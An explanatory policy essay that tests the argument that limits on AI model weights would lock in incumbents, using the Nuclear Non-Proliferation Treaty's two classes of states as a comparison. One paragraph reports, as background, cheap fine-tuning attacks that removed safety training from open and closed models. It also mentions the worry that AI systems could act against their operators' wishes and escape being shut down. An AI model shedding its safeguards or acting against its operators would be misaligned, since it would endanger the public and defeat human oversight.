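# The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the haves-and-have-nots objection to limits on AI model weights

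## What the objection says

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and has been in force since 1970. It counts the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Some researchers and campaigners now want international rules to stop developers from publishing their most capable AI models for anyone to download. The haves-and-have-nots objection is that such rules would protect the position of those who already have the technology and shut out the rest, as critics believe the NPT did with nuclear weapons.

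### Weights, downloads and hosted access

An AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called model weights. A computer sets these numbers during training by running huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusting them a little at a time. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the weights as parameters that "encode what a trained model has learned". Anyone with the file and enough compute (computing power, which comes mainly from specialised chips) can run or change the model.

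Most people never get the file and have only hosted access. The weights stay on computers that belong to the developer or a cloud company, and the user sends in a question and gets back an answer. The provider can refuse the question, watch for abuse, change the model overnight or end the service. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic closed all public access to its latest models because of US export controls on them, Fortune (2026) reported. The models were offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

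In an open-weight release, the developer posts the file of weights. Anyone can download it, run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on new examples so that it behaves differently. "Open-weight" is narrower than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that open source traditionally covers the code and data too, and that many supposedly open AI releases leave those out. So a company or country that downloads the weights gets a finished model, but not everything it would need to build the next one.

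A release is also permanent. Özcan and colleagues write that these models "come with no undo button", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point. Once other people have downloaded the file, the developer can't withdraw their copies or repair a flaw in them, even by deleting the original. Licence terms don't help much either. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway.

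### Why some people want a limit

The most common worry is misuse. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists experiments that did this, including one in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of compute. Tech Policy Press reports that a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and got an answer, though it may not have worked. Closed models have the same weakness. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment that compromised the safeguards of an OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, with ten examples and for less than 20 cents. Both attacks cost little, so the important difference is that OpenAI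 can close an account or fix its service, while nobody can do that to a file on a stranger's disk. The other worry is loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against their operators' wishes and that the operators can't stop. If the weights were public, there would be no single place to switch such a system off. But this worry applies to the leading laboratories as well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* ties it to developers' growing use of AI to automate their own safety and oversight work, which a rule about publishing weights wouldn't affect.

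A weight limit is any binding international rule that forbids or restricts publishing or transferring the weights of models above some threshold. The threshold might be the size of the training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual steps of arithmetic), or a result on tests for dangerous abilities. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold could still sell hosted access but couldn't publish the weights, or perhaps even share them with a partner abroad. Whether the rule would also apply to people who download the weights is an open question. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* criticizes bills in the US Congress that would make it a crime to upload an unlicensed model, or even to download one. No such treaty exists, but national measures are closer to being adopted. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026)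 reported that by July 2026 both Washington and Beijing had signalled that they meant to restrict open-weight models.

### The argument, premise by premise

Critics rarely set the objection out in full. With its premises written down, it goes like this:

1. A few states and companies already hold the strongest AI models.
2. Everyone else obtains comparable models mainly because somebody publishes the weights.
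3. A weight limit would close that route while leaving the leaders' own models, chips and staff untouched.
4. Advanced AI helps its holders to earn money, do research and build better AI, so their advantage would compound once the route was closed.
5. The people and countries on the wrong side of the line never fairly agreed to it.

Critics conclude that a weight limit would give legal protection to a lead that might otherwise have faded, and would disadvantage people who had no real say in the matter.

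The objection relies heavily on the claim about publication, which is truer for some countries than for others. Most countries can't train a leading model because they lack the chips, the energy and the people. Gomes argues that downloading a model lets them partly get around a barrier they couldn't otherwise get past. China is in a different position, since its companies train strong models themselves. Moonshot AI, a Chinese firm, published the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Sharma notes that the model is within one generation of the American frontier by independent measures. Because China is a source of open weights, a rule against publishing them would make it lose customers and influence before it lost capability. There are also other routes to capability, such as distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of somebody else's. Hosted access is enough for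 that.

The claim that the leaders would lose nothing is true if a treaty only bans publishing weights, but false if it also caps what the leaders can train. Some supporters of limits have reason to want such a cap, because the fear of losing control of AI is about the leaders' own models.

Consent is the hardest of these to judge. A defender of weight limits can say that a treaty binds only the states that sign it. A critic can answer that signing means little if states that refuse lose access to chips and hosted models that only the leaders can supply. Companies, researchers and ordinary users in a signatory state also don't get to sign the treaty themselves.

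### Whose exclusion?

People who press the objection have different losers in mind, and the NPT comparison fits some of them much better than others.

The version of the objection about states fits the NPT most closely, because the treaty is an agreement among states and sorts them into classes. A good example is *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*. It begins with President Eisenhower's offer in the 1950s to share peaceful nuclear technology under American oversight, and with the sanctions Pakistan later faced over its own nuclear programme. In its account, nuclear expertise "was leased, with the lessor retaining the right of eviction". The essay treats American AI exports as the same kind of lease. Its best evidence is the June 2026 episode, when universities and firms around the world briefly lost models they had already built into their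 work. The complaint is as much about the US being able to revoke access as about unequal rank. A US Commerce Department memo can't take away a model that a country has downloaded and runs on its own machines.

The version about companies has little to do with nuclear history. A weight limit would shut out a start-up in California even though it is based in the country with the most privileged position in AI. Critics who make this objection usually speak of regulatory capture, where established firms shape the rules to keep rivals out. They include David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). In *Openness Made All of This Possible*, published during the July 2026 dispute over restricting Chinese models, the Open Source Initiative argues that start-ups that build products from free, modifiable models would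 have to rent from a handful of closed providers, "with pricing set by the very incumbents advocating for restrictions".

Users and researchers raise the objection too. Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, fears that a few private firms will choose who can work on the most advanced AI. He accepts that the dangers are real, and he wants a research commons with enough resources to compete rather than unconditional openness. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Scientists value open weights because they can examine the model's internals and alter them, which ordinary hosted access doesn't allow.

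Because of these differences, an answer to the objection may satisfy some objectors but not others. Cheap hosted access might satisfy a hospital that only wants a good model. It would do less for a researcher who needs to study the weights, and it wouldn't reassure a government that expects to be cut off in a crisis.

### Who has pressed it since 2023

The argument predates the current dispute. In May 2023, when extinction risk from AI had just become a mainstream topic, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks from technology have tended to come from the people who control it. Six weeks later, Howard (2023) warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing AI models would end up "concentrating power in unsustainable ways".

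The nuclear comparison became explicit the same year in Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology and subtitled "Non-proliferation only benefits incumbents". They were replying to people who wanted to treat AI as the world treats nuclear weapons, with only licensed organisations allowed to build the most advanced models. Such a limit on building models goes further than a limit on publishing them. They also argued that non-proliferation wouldn't work, because training costs fall so fast that licensing would delay the spread of these models by a few years at most. But if the barrier will fail within a few years, it can't also permanently fix the ranking of states and companies, as the lock-in charge claims. A critic can hold both claims by saying that the law-abiding would obey while others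 cheated, but that is a different injustice from the one in the five premises.

For a while, the US government provisionally sided with the critics. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recounts that in 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but advised building the capacity to monitor them and to act later.

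The dispute resumed in July 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared and American officials began to consider measures against Chinese open models. On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, led the effort, and about 270 companies and organisations signed, including Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Hugging Face and Mozilla. The signatories argue that open weights keep the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". Relying on a few closed models, they write, creates single points of failure and "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers". They concede that open weights "carry real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers have, and that many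 outside eyes find flaws faster than one company can.

The letter is a strong statement of the version about companies, but close to the opposite of the version about states. Its have-nots are American start-ups, factories, hospitals and universities. One benefit the signatories promise is to "extend American technological leadership". A Brazilian or Pakistani minister might welcome the free models, but the signatories do not argue for equality among nations.

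### Amodei's reply

Anthropic was the only leading AI company that declined to sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on its website on 27 July: "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that forbidding American firms to use Chinese open models would shield American AI companies from competition and do nothing about his two main fears. These are an authoritarian government having the most powerful AI and the use of AI in cyber or biological attacks.

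He asked for three other things: no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and, for some uses, strengthen competition, but he doubted that broad access favours defenders. He suggested that in biology, an attacker with a capable model might move quickly while the defence took years.

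Amodei's denial is clear, but the objection can still apply to his position. Chip controls divide countries into those that may buy chips and those that may not, regardless of any limits on weights. The testing he wants would take place before release and, he says, would have to be global. He doesn't specify what should happen to an open-weight model that fails. If its developer may not publish it, the test is a limit on weights, though one based on danger rather than on nationality or on who built such a model first.

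Both sides have money at stake, and their interests are too mixed to show who is right. Anthropic sells hosted access, and free models of similar quality undercut it. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, open or closed, and the chip controls that Amodei favours would cost it sales in China. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon rent out the machines that run many open models, and many smaller signatories build their products on free weights. Axios pointed out that OpenAI and Google signed although their own businesses still depend on closed models, and only days earlier OpenAI had been warning Washington about the risks of powerful open ones.

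### What the comparison has to settle

The letter's signatories never mention the NPT, and Huang rejects nuclear analogies. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* reports his response to one that Amodei had used about chips. The people who bring up the treaty are often those who want strict limits. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, think a non-proliferation regime may be the necessary foundation for governing AI. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a possible treaty, the speaker describes the NPT as bluntly as a critic would, summing it up as "Let's keep the nuclear states with nukes", with nuclear power for everyone else as compensation.

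In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She finds that plans that rely on a club of advanced states risk deepening global stratification, and that critics have said the same of the nuclear regime. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest article in AI Frontiers, rejects the parallel altogether, arguing that it "inflates expectations" and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

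Does the NPT work the way both its admirers and its critics assume? Would the proposed AI limits divide countries, as the treaty does, or apply to certain models? Uranium is hard to enrich but model weights are easy to copy, so a division in AI probably couldn't last as long as the nuclear one has. In 1968, the states without nuclear weapons also received promises about peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament. How far have those promises been kept? If the record is poor, could a better offer on AI, either guaranteed access or limits that also bind the leading AI countries, persuade any states to sign?

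## How the NPT divides states into two classes

The third paragraph of Article IX of the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state in one sentence, instead of listing such states. A state's duties under Articles I, II and III depend on whether it meets that definition. The United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) publishes the text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

### What each class promises

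Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help or encourage any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. The article does not limit how many weapons the five may build or how far they may improve them. One nuclear-weapon state may help another with its designs, as the United States has long helped Britain, because the ban on assistance covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states.

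In Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states make matching promises not to accept nuclear weapons from anybody, not to make or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek or accept help in making them. The ban covers every kind of nuclear explosive device, so a government can't get around it by saying it only wants explosions for mining or digging canals.

Article III adds inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of nuclear material, monitors plants and sends inspectors to check that nobody diverts the material to weapons. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must accept these checks, called safeguards, on all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, at home or anywhere under its control. Nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. Under the treaty, a power company in Japan has to account to international inspectors for its fuel, but one in the United States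 does not. All five nuclear-weapon states have since voluntarily opened some civil plants to the IAEA. The paragraph of Article III on exports does bind both classes. No member may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material.

Some provisions apply to both classes. Every member has a right to peaceful nuclear energy under Article IV and promises under Article VI to negotiate towards disarmament. Any member can also leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

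### A line drawn by date

Article IX(3) defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty opened for signature eighteen months after that date, when no more states could qualify. China was the last to do so, with a test in October 1964.

The treaty gives no reason for using a date, but a date in the past removes the incentive to test a bomb before joining. If the definition had depended on having weapons at the time of joining, a government could have qualified as a nuclear-weapon state by testing first and signing afterwards, and the treaty would have encouraged the spread it was meant to prevent. A definition based on explosions is also easier to apply than one based on possession, because other countries can detect a test more easily than a hidden stockpile.

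The drawback is that nothing a state does later can change its class. India tested a device in 1974 and has an arsenal today, but under the treaty's definition it is a non-nuclear-weapon state and could join only by giving up its weapons. Britain would still be a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty even if it dismantled every warhead it owns.

The NPT's cutoff date is the strongest evidence for the charge of discrimination. Many rules treat people differently because of what they do or how dangerous they are, but the NPT treats two countries with similar arsenals and records differently because one tested in 1964 and the other in 1974. An AI treaty would copy that feature if it reserved a right for whoever had trained a powerful model by a certain date, but not if it applied the same test to every new model.

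### Who wanted the treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were the treaty's depositaries, and it couldn't enter into force until all three had ratified it. France and China, the other two nuclear-weapon states, joined only in 1992, so critics who describe five powers getting together to award themselves a status are wrong about those two.

It is closer to the truth about Washington and Moscow, though their cooperation was not inevitable. Five years before the Soviet Union co-sponsored the treaty, American intelligence agencies judged in the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) that Moscow wanted to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but not enough to make major changes in its policy.

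Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, try to explain the change by combining two existing accounts of the NPT. In one, the treaty is a grand bargain that most states accepted because it suited them. In the other, it is a cartel in which the two superpowers forced restraint on everybody else. Coe and Vaynman argue that most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers and complied willingly, but a few wanted the bomb regardless, and the superpowers had to coerce them. In their view, the superpowers could do this only because there were so few such states.

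The superpowers also had to act together. Maddux and Macdonald (2017), discussing the argument in *Article Review Forum 68*, explain that this let the superpowers share the burden of enforcement and kept either from exploiting the other's restraint. If the US alone had punished its allies for seeking weapons, it would have damaged its own alliances while the Soviet Union bore none of the burden.

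Coe and Vaynman trace this collusion to the trouble each superpower had with a newly nuclear ally, France for the US and China for the Soviet Union. Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who reviewed their article for the same forum, doubts that these quarrels were decisive. He thinks the Soviets worried mainly about West Germany. The Americans had been willing to share some nuclear arrangements with their allies while Soviet missiles couldn't reach the US. Once they could, a war started by another country became much more dangerous, and Washington wanted as few countries as possible to control nuclear weapons.

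On either account the superpowers acted out of self-interest, but that doesn't show that other states lost by it. A panel advising President Johnson argued in its January 1965 *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation* (Office of the Historian) that the spread of nuclear weapons endangered all countries and gave them a common interest in stopping it. The panel also thought any such arrangement was vulnerable, because other states were unlikely to abstain indefinitely if the two superpowers continued their own arms race.

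Many non-aligned states, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc, had reached the same view. They wanted a treaty with obligations on both sides, and in 1965 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for a balance of duties between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. According to the think tank BASIC, they agreed to give up nuclear weapons permanently in return for a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament negotiations. They received no guarantee that anyone would defend them. Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", and the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* records that many non-aligned states openly called it unfair and discriminatory.

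Even so, most governments supported the treaty. In June 1968, 95 states voted for the text in the General Assembly. The roll call that the IAEA printed with the treaty shows that only Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it. Another 21 states abstained, including India, Brazil, Argentina and France. South Africa voted in favour and later built nuclear weapons.

### India's case

India has made the fullest case against the two classes. Jaswant Singh (1998), then senior adviser to the Indian prime minister, gave the best-known statement of it in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, published in the American journal *Foreign Affairs* after India had tested its own nuclear weapons. The essay is one-sided, since it is partly a defence of those tests, but it is also the clearest account of why a large democracy would refuse a treaty that most of the world accepted.

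His account begins with China, which attacked India across the Himalayas in 1962 and tested its first bomb two years later. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri tentatively looked into an underground nuclear explosion. Meanwhile, India asked for international security guarantees but didn't get them. In 1965 it had also called for a non-proliferation treaty that didn't discriminate. The treaty offered in 1968 counted China as a nuclear-weapon state but would have required India to renounce nuclear weapons for good. India decided not to sign, and in 1974 it carried out its first nuclear test.

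Singh argues that every country's security interests are equally legitimate, and that respecting them requires either universal disarmament or equal security for everybody. He objects to a regime in which some states rely on nuclear weapons and lecture others for wanting them. If deterrence works in the West, he asks, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?"

Singh's have-nots are the states with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear protector, which by his count were only those in Africa and southern Asia. He points out that the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea, Australia and most of the Americas didn't need their own bombs because American ones protected them. He calls these different standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". On this view, a treaty that gives Canada and India identical duties can be tolerable for Canada but not for India.

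Singh gives several reasons why India, after waiting 24 years, tested again in 1998. In 1995 the members had extended the NPT indefinitely, which in his view made the five arsenals permanently legitimate. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests couldn't enter into force until 44 named countries, including India, had joined, and Singh regarded this as coercion. He also accused China of passing nuclear and missile technology to Pakistan while the United States ignored it. India set off three devices on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May. Pakistan responded with tests on 28 and 30 May. Singh stresses, correctly, that India had broken no treaty, since it had never joined the ones that prohibited its tests.

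Singh does not, however, apply his principle of equal security to Pakistan. If equal security means that any threatened state may have nuclear weapons, then Pakistan was entitled to them for much the same reason as India. Yet Singh condemns China's help to Pakistan as a flagrant violation of the NPT. He rejects the treaty as a limit on India while complaining that nobody enforces it against India's rival, a position that is understandable as a national interest but departs from the universal principle he began with.

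Another explanation, from the Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence*, attributes the tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders that the weapons were essential and a widespread public desire for international recognition. A critic in the South Asian magazine Himal argued that India had become safer over the previous decade because its relations with China and other neighbours had improved, and dismissed the talk of fighting nuclear apartheid as an excuse. But Strobe Talbott, the American official who negotiated with Singh after the tests, took the grievance seriously. In a chapter published by Brookings (2016), he traces India's decision to long-standing differences over the rules.

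Ten years after the tests, India received much of what it wanted without joining the NPT. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of countries that export nuclear goods, exempted India from its rule against selling to states that don't accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. India agreed to separate its civil plants from its military ones, put the civil ones under IAEA safeguards and continue its voluntary halt to testing. It kept its weapons and could now buy reactors and uranium from abroad, which it had struggled to do since 1974.

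India's exemption shows that the division was less rigid in practice than in law, but it did not make the arrangement fairer. Countries such as Brazil and South Africa had given up the nuclear option to join the treaty in good standing, while India obtained civil nuclear trade and kept its bombs. The suppliers made the exception under pressure from the US, which wanted closer relations with a large democracy next to China, so a smaller state could not expect the same treatment.

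### The other exceptions

Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT either. Pakistan has tested nuclear weapons and openly declares that it has them. Israel neither confirms nor denies having any, but almost every outside expert believes it does.

The US didn't treat these programmes as harshly as the treaty's logic might suggest. In archival work that Maddux and Macdonald discuss, Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller found that the US tried to stop Israel, Pakistan and South Africa from building weapons and, when that failed, tried to persuade them to keep quiet and not test. With Pakistan, other interests sometimes came first. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said the US still objected to the Pakistani programme but would set the matter aside for now. Among the states the treaty was meant to keep from getting nuclear weapons, those that were friendly and useful to a superpower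 had more leeway than others.

North Korea, the only member to have left the treaty, joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first device in 2006. South Africa, by contrast, built six bombs in secret, dismantled them and joined in 1991. Because it had not tested a device before 1967, it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

### Did the treaty freeze anything?

The NPT fixed the membership of the two classes in law, but the number of countries that have nuclear weapons has still risen. It was five when the treaty opened for signature (or six, if Israel already had a bomb) and is nine today: the original five, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Judging how well the treaty limited the spread requires estimating how many countries would have nuclear weapons without it.

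People who credit the NPT with a great success often start with a warning from President Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*. He said on 21 March that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. By 1975 there were at most seven, counting Israel.

The contrast is less impressive than it looks. Kennedy was answering a question about whether he still hoped for a nuclear test ban, and his figures described what might happen if the effort failed. It partly succeeded that summer, when the US, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing everywhere except underground. He was also arguing for the ban, which gave him a reason to choose alarming numbers. In a June 1963 estimate, three months after he spoke, the CIA and other US intelligence agencies were less alarmed. They identified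 eight countries, besides the four that already had nuclear weapons, that could afford to build and deliver them within a decade, but believed that only China had started and that Israel would probably try.

| Country | Estimated time to a first test, once the government decided | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| China | Already under way; possibly 1964 | Tested in October 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 years | No nuclear weapons |
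| Israel | 2–3 years | Undeclared arsenal |
| Sweden | 2–3 years | No nuclear weapons |
| West Germany | 4–5 years | No nuclear weapons |
| India | 4–5 years | Tested in 1974 |
| Italy | 5–6 years | No nuclear weapons |
| Japan | 5–6 years | No nuclear weapons |

Five of the eight never built a bomb, and all five joined the NPT. But before the treaty existed, the agencies had seen no weapons programme in any of the five. The agencies estimated that a minimal programme would cost $140–180 million up to the first explosion, which all eight could afford, and they expected political and military motives to matter more than wealth or skill. Four of the five were also American allies, protected by American nuclear weapons. The treaty may have confirmed a choice these governments would have made anyway.

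The agencies also thought that China would refuse to sign an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and that France and Israel might refuse too. They expected the agreement to still inhibit other countries that stayed out and strengthen opponents of the bomb inside them. Their forecast of who would refuse was good, but it is much harder to establish whether they were right about the effect.

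Statistical studies have reached different conclusions about whether the NPT limits proliferation. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, cites a survey of 13 such studies. Six found that members of the treaty were less likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The data are poor because governments hide their weapons programmes and very few have succeeded, so reclassifying one or two cases can change a study's result.

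A worse problem is that countries choose whether to join. If members seek the bomb less often than non-members, the treaty might have restrained them, or the countries that never wanted a bomb might have joined because they had nothing to give up. In the second case, we would be crediting the treaty with decisions made before it existed. Researchers can't settle this by asking governments, since a government that secretly wanted weapons would deny it.

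Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, made the most careful attempt to get around this. Their unit is the country-year, such as Sweden in 1975. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then matched members' country-years with non-members' country-years that were similar on this and other measures. The idea is that if two countries were equally inclined to join, a difference in their later behaviour is more likely to come from the treaty.

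They estimated that a simulated state at high risk of seeking nuclear weapons had a 6.65% chance of pursuing them in a given year if it was outside the treaty, against 1.14% if it was a member. Both figures would be far too high for a typical country. If the yearly chances stayed constant, the high-risk state would have about a 50% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons within a decade outside the treaty, and about an 11% chance as a member.

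That is a large effect, but the matching accounts only for things researchers can measure. Two governments may look the same in the data even though one has a private ambition that the other lacks. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their finding. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far, and adds that the question may never have a conclusive one. Nobody assigned treaty membership at random, and researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the treaty.

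Comparing members with non-members could also understate the regime's effect. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, and they argue that the superpowers put pressure on states that refused to join as well as on those that cheated. If they are right, the regime would have restrained some non-members too, narrowing the gap between the two groups.

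No state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. North Korea weakens that claim because it did much of the work while still a member, though it tested a weapon only after leaving. The treaty probably did slow the spread of nuclear weapons. It held back the states that accepted it, including some of the richest in the world, but failed to stop a few determined ones, most of which had never signed.

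### What a non-nuclear state gains

The best argument for the treaty is that its limits on the weaker states benefited those states as well as the stronger ones, because each weaker state gained from the others' restraint.

Two rival neighbours without nuclear weapons might each be content if neither had the bomb, worse off if both built it at great expense, and worst off if only the other had it. Either could build a bomb it doesn't want because it suspects its rival is building one. A promise by both to abstain helps, and inspectors who can check the promise help more. The safeguards that only non-nuclear states must accept therefore partly serve other non-nuclear states. Inspections in West Germany, for example, reassured Poland and Italy as well as Washington and Moscow.

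In Coe and Vaynman's theory, the great powers reassure other states as well as coerce them. Hal Brands, another reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, identifies the expectation that the great powers will stop other aspirants as crucial to restraint. A government can give up the bomb more easily if it believes that doing so won't leave it behind its peers.

The argument is a good one, and it explains why so many states without nuclear weapons voted for an unequal treaty. It shows why a country would want its neighbours to forgo nuclear weapons, but not why five other countries should keep theirs. Argentina and Brazil, which both abstained in the 1968 vote and had long been suspicious of each other's nuclear programmes, managed to restrain each other as equals by setting up a joint inspection agency in 1991, several years before either joined the NPT. The defence of the privileged class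 has to be more practical. In 1968 the five already had the bomb and weren't going to give it up in order to sign, and a treaty without the superpowers would have had nobody to enforce it.

That makes the benefit depend on the superpowers' willingness to keep enforcing it. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, in *A subtle call to greatness*, argue that states that refused to join could evade pressure during the Cold War by exploiting the superpowers' rivalry, and that American efforts against proliferation grew much stronger after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Quincy Institute's January 2026 brief, *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, warns that competition among the US, China and Russia is now eroding the cooperation that the regime was built on.

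The argument also fails for a country whose most dangerous neighbour is in the privileged class. The treaty allowed China to keep its bomb, and nothing India gained from Swedish or Japanese restraint would have made up for that. Mutual restraint could have satisfied India only if it covered China or came with a protector that India trusted.

The argument that countries without nuclear weapons gain from their neighbours' restraint relies on a particular feature of those weapons: a neighbour's bomb makes a country less safe and does it no good. But if a university across the border downloads an AI model to study proteins, nobody nearby is worse off, and some may benefit. Before countries denied model weights could count their neighbours' restraint as a gain, someone would have to show that the models were dangerous enough for their spread to threaten everyone.

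## Which AI proposals would create two classes

If governments agreed that some AI models were too dangerous for anyone to publish, they would still have to settle who may keep such models, who may train the next ones, who decides, and what everyone else must give up. An agreement could copy the NPT's two classes or reject them, and the proposals of 2024 and 2025 differ widely on this.

### Unequal rules and unequal results

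A rule discriminates in law when it treats two states differently because of who they are or what they did in the past, even though they now behave the same way. Under the NPT, Britain may build a new warhead and Brazil may not. A rule discriminates only in effect when its wording is the same for everyone but it hurts some more because they start from different positions. If a county bans new wells during a drought, the ban applies to every farmer but hardly affects one who dug a well last year.

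Discrimination in law isn't always worse than discrimination in effect. A government could choose a neutral-sounding threshold because it knows the threshold will restrict only its rivals. But the two kinds call for different remedies. A state that objects to its legal status wants the rule rewritten, while a state that only starts out behind might accept compensation or time to catch up.

### NPT+: a club of AI powers

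The proposal closest to the NPT is "NPT+", which Emery-Xu and colleagues described in 2024 as one of several ways to govern AI powerful enough to transform economies and armies. A few major powers would keep and continue developing the technology, and would agree among themselves on rules for its use. All other states would go without it and receive economic help in return, perhaps including hosted access to the major powers' models.

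The members would make the decisions, and they might not need anyone else's agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a non-proliferation regime can be a treaty, an informal arrangement among exporters or a single country's export controls, and they count this flexibility as a practical strength. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their exports of arms and of goods with military uses, is not based on a treaty. A critic would call this flexibility the main defect, since an excluded state could lose access to the technology without having agreed to anything.

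Their other reasons for considering a club are also about what great powers will accept. A club strengthens the members' position and spares them intrusive inspections, because watching what crosses a border is easier than watching what happens inside a country. Cheating also does less damage, they reason, because the tenth state to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first did.

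Emery-Xu and colleagues concede almost all of the have-nots' complaint, writing that NPT+ "could easily bifurcate international society into 'haves' and 'have-nots'". They think a guaranteed share of the economic benefits would soften the division, but that a stratified world is probably unavoidable if only some nations may have the technology. They add in a footnote that AI's economies of scale have already left small countries at the mercy of larger ones, whatever the law says. A country that is behind today is free to try to catch up, but under NPT+ it would be breaking the rules if it did. NPT+ would therefore do more than record an existing inequality, though a defender could cite the footnote to argue otherwise.

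NPT+ discriminates between states in law, and that would be hard to fix. Admitting any state that met a published safety standard would be fairer than using a cut-off date. But the club is meant to keep the number of developers small, and a standard that many states could meet would defeat that purpose. A small club might also be unsafe if its members kept taking bigger risks to get ahead of one another. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat that as an open question and think it is too soon to choose between NPT+, verified limits for everyone and a single international monopoly on the most advanced AI.

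### The AI Diffusion Rule: countries in tiers

The US government's AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries by how much AI they could have. It covered both advanced chips and model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, published the rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office.

For chips, the rule had roughly three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners, such as Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy them with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost none. Most of the world, including India, Brazil and Poland, faced national caps. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that companies from the US and certain allied countries could also get a single authorisation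 to build data centres almost anywhere in the world. Companies from other countries that were not under embargo could get one only for specified locations. The rule therefore discriminated in law between Japanese and Indian companies with identical security, and neither country had a vote on it.

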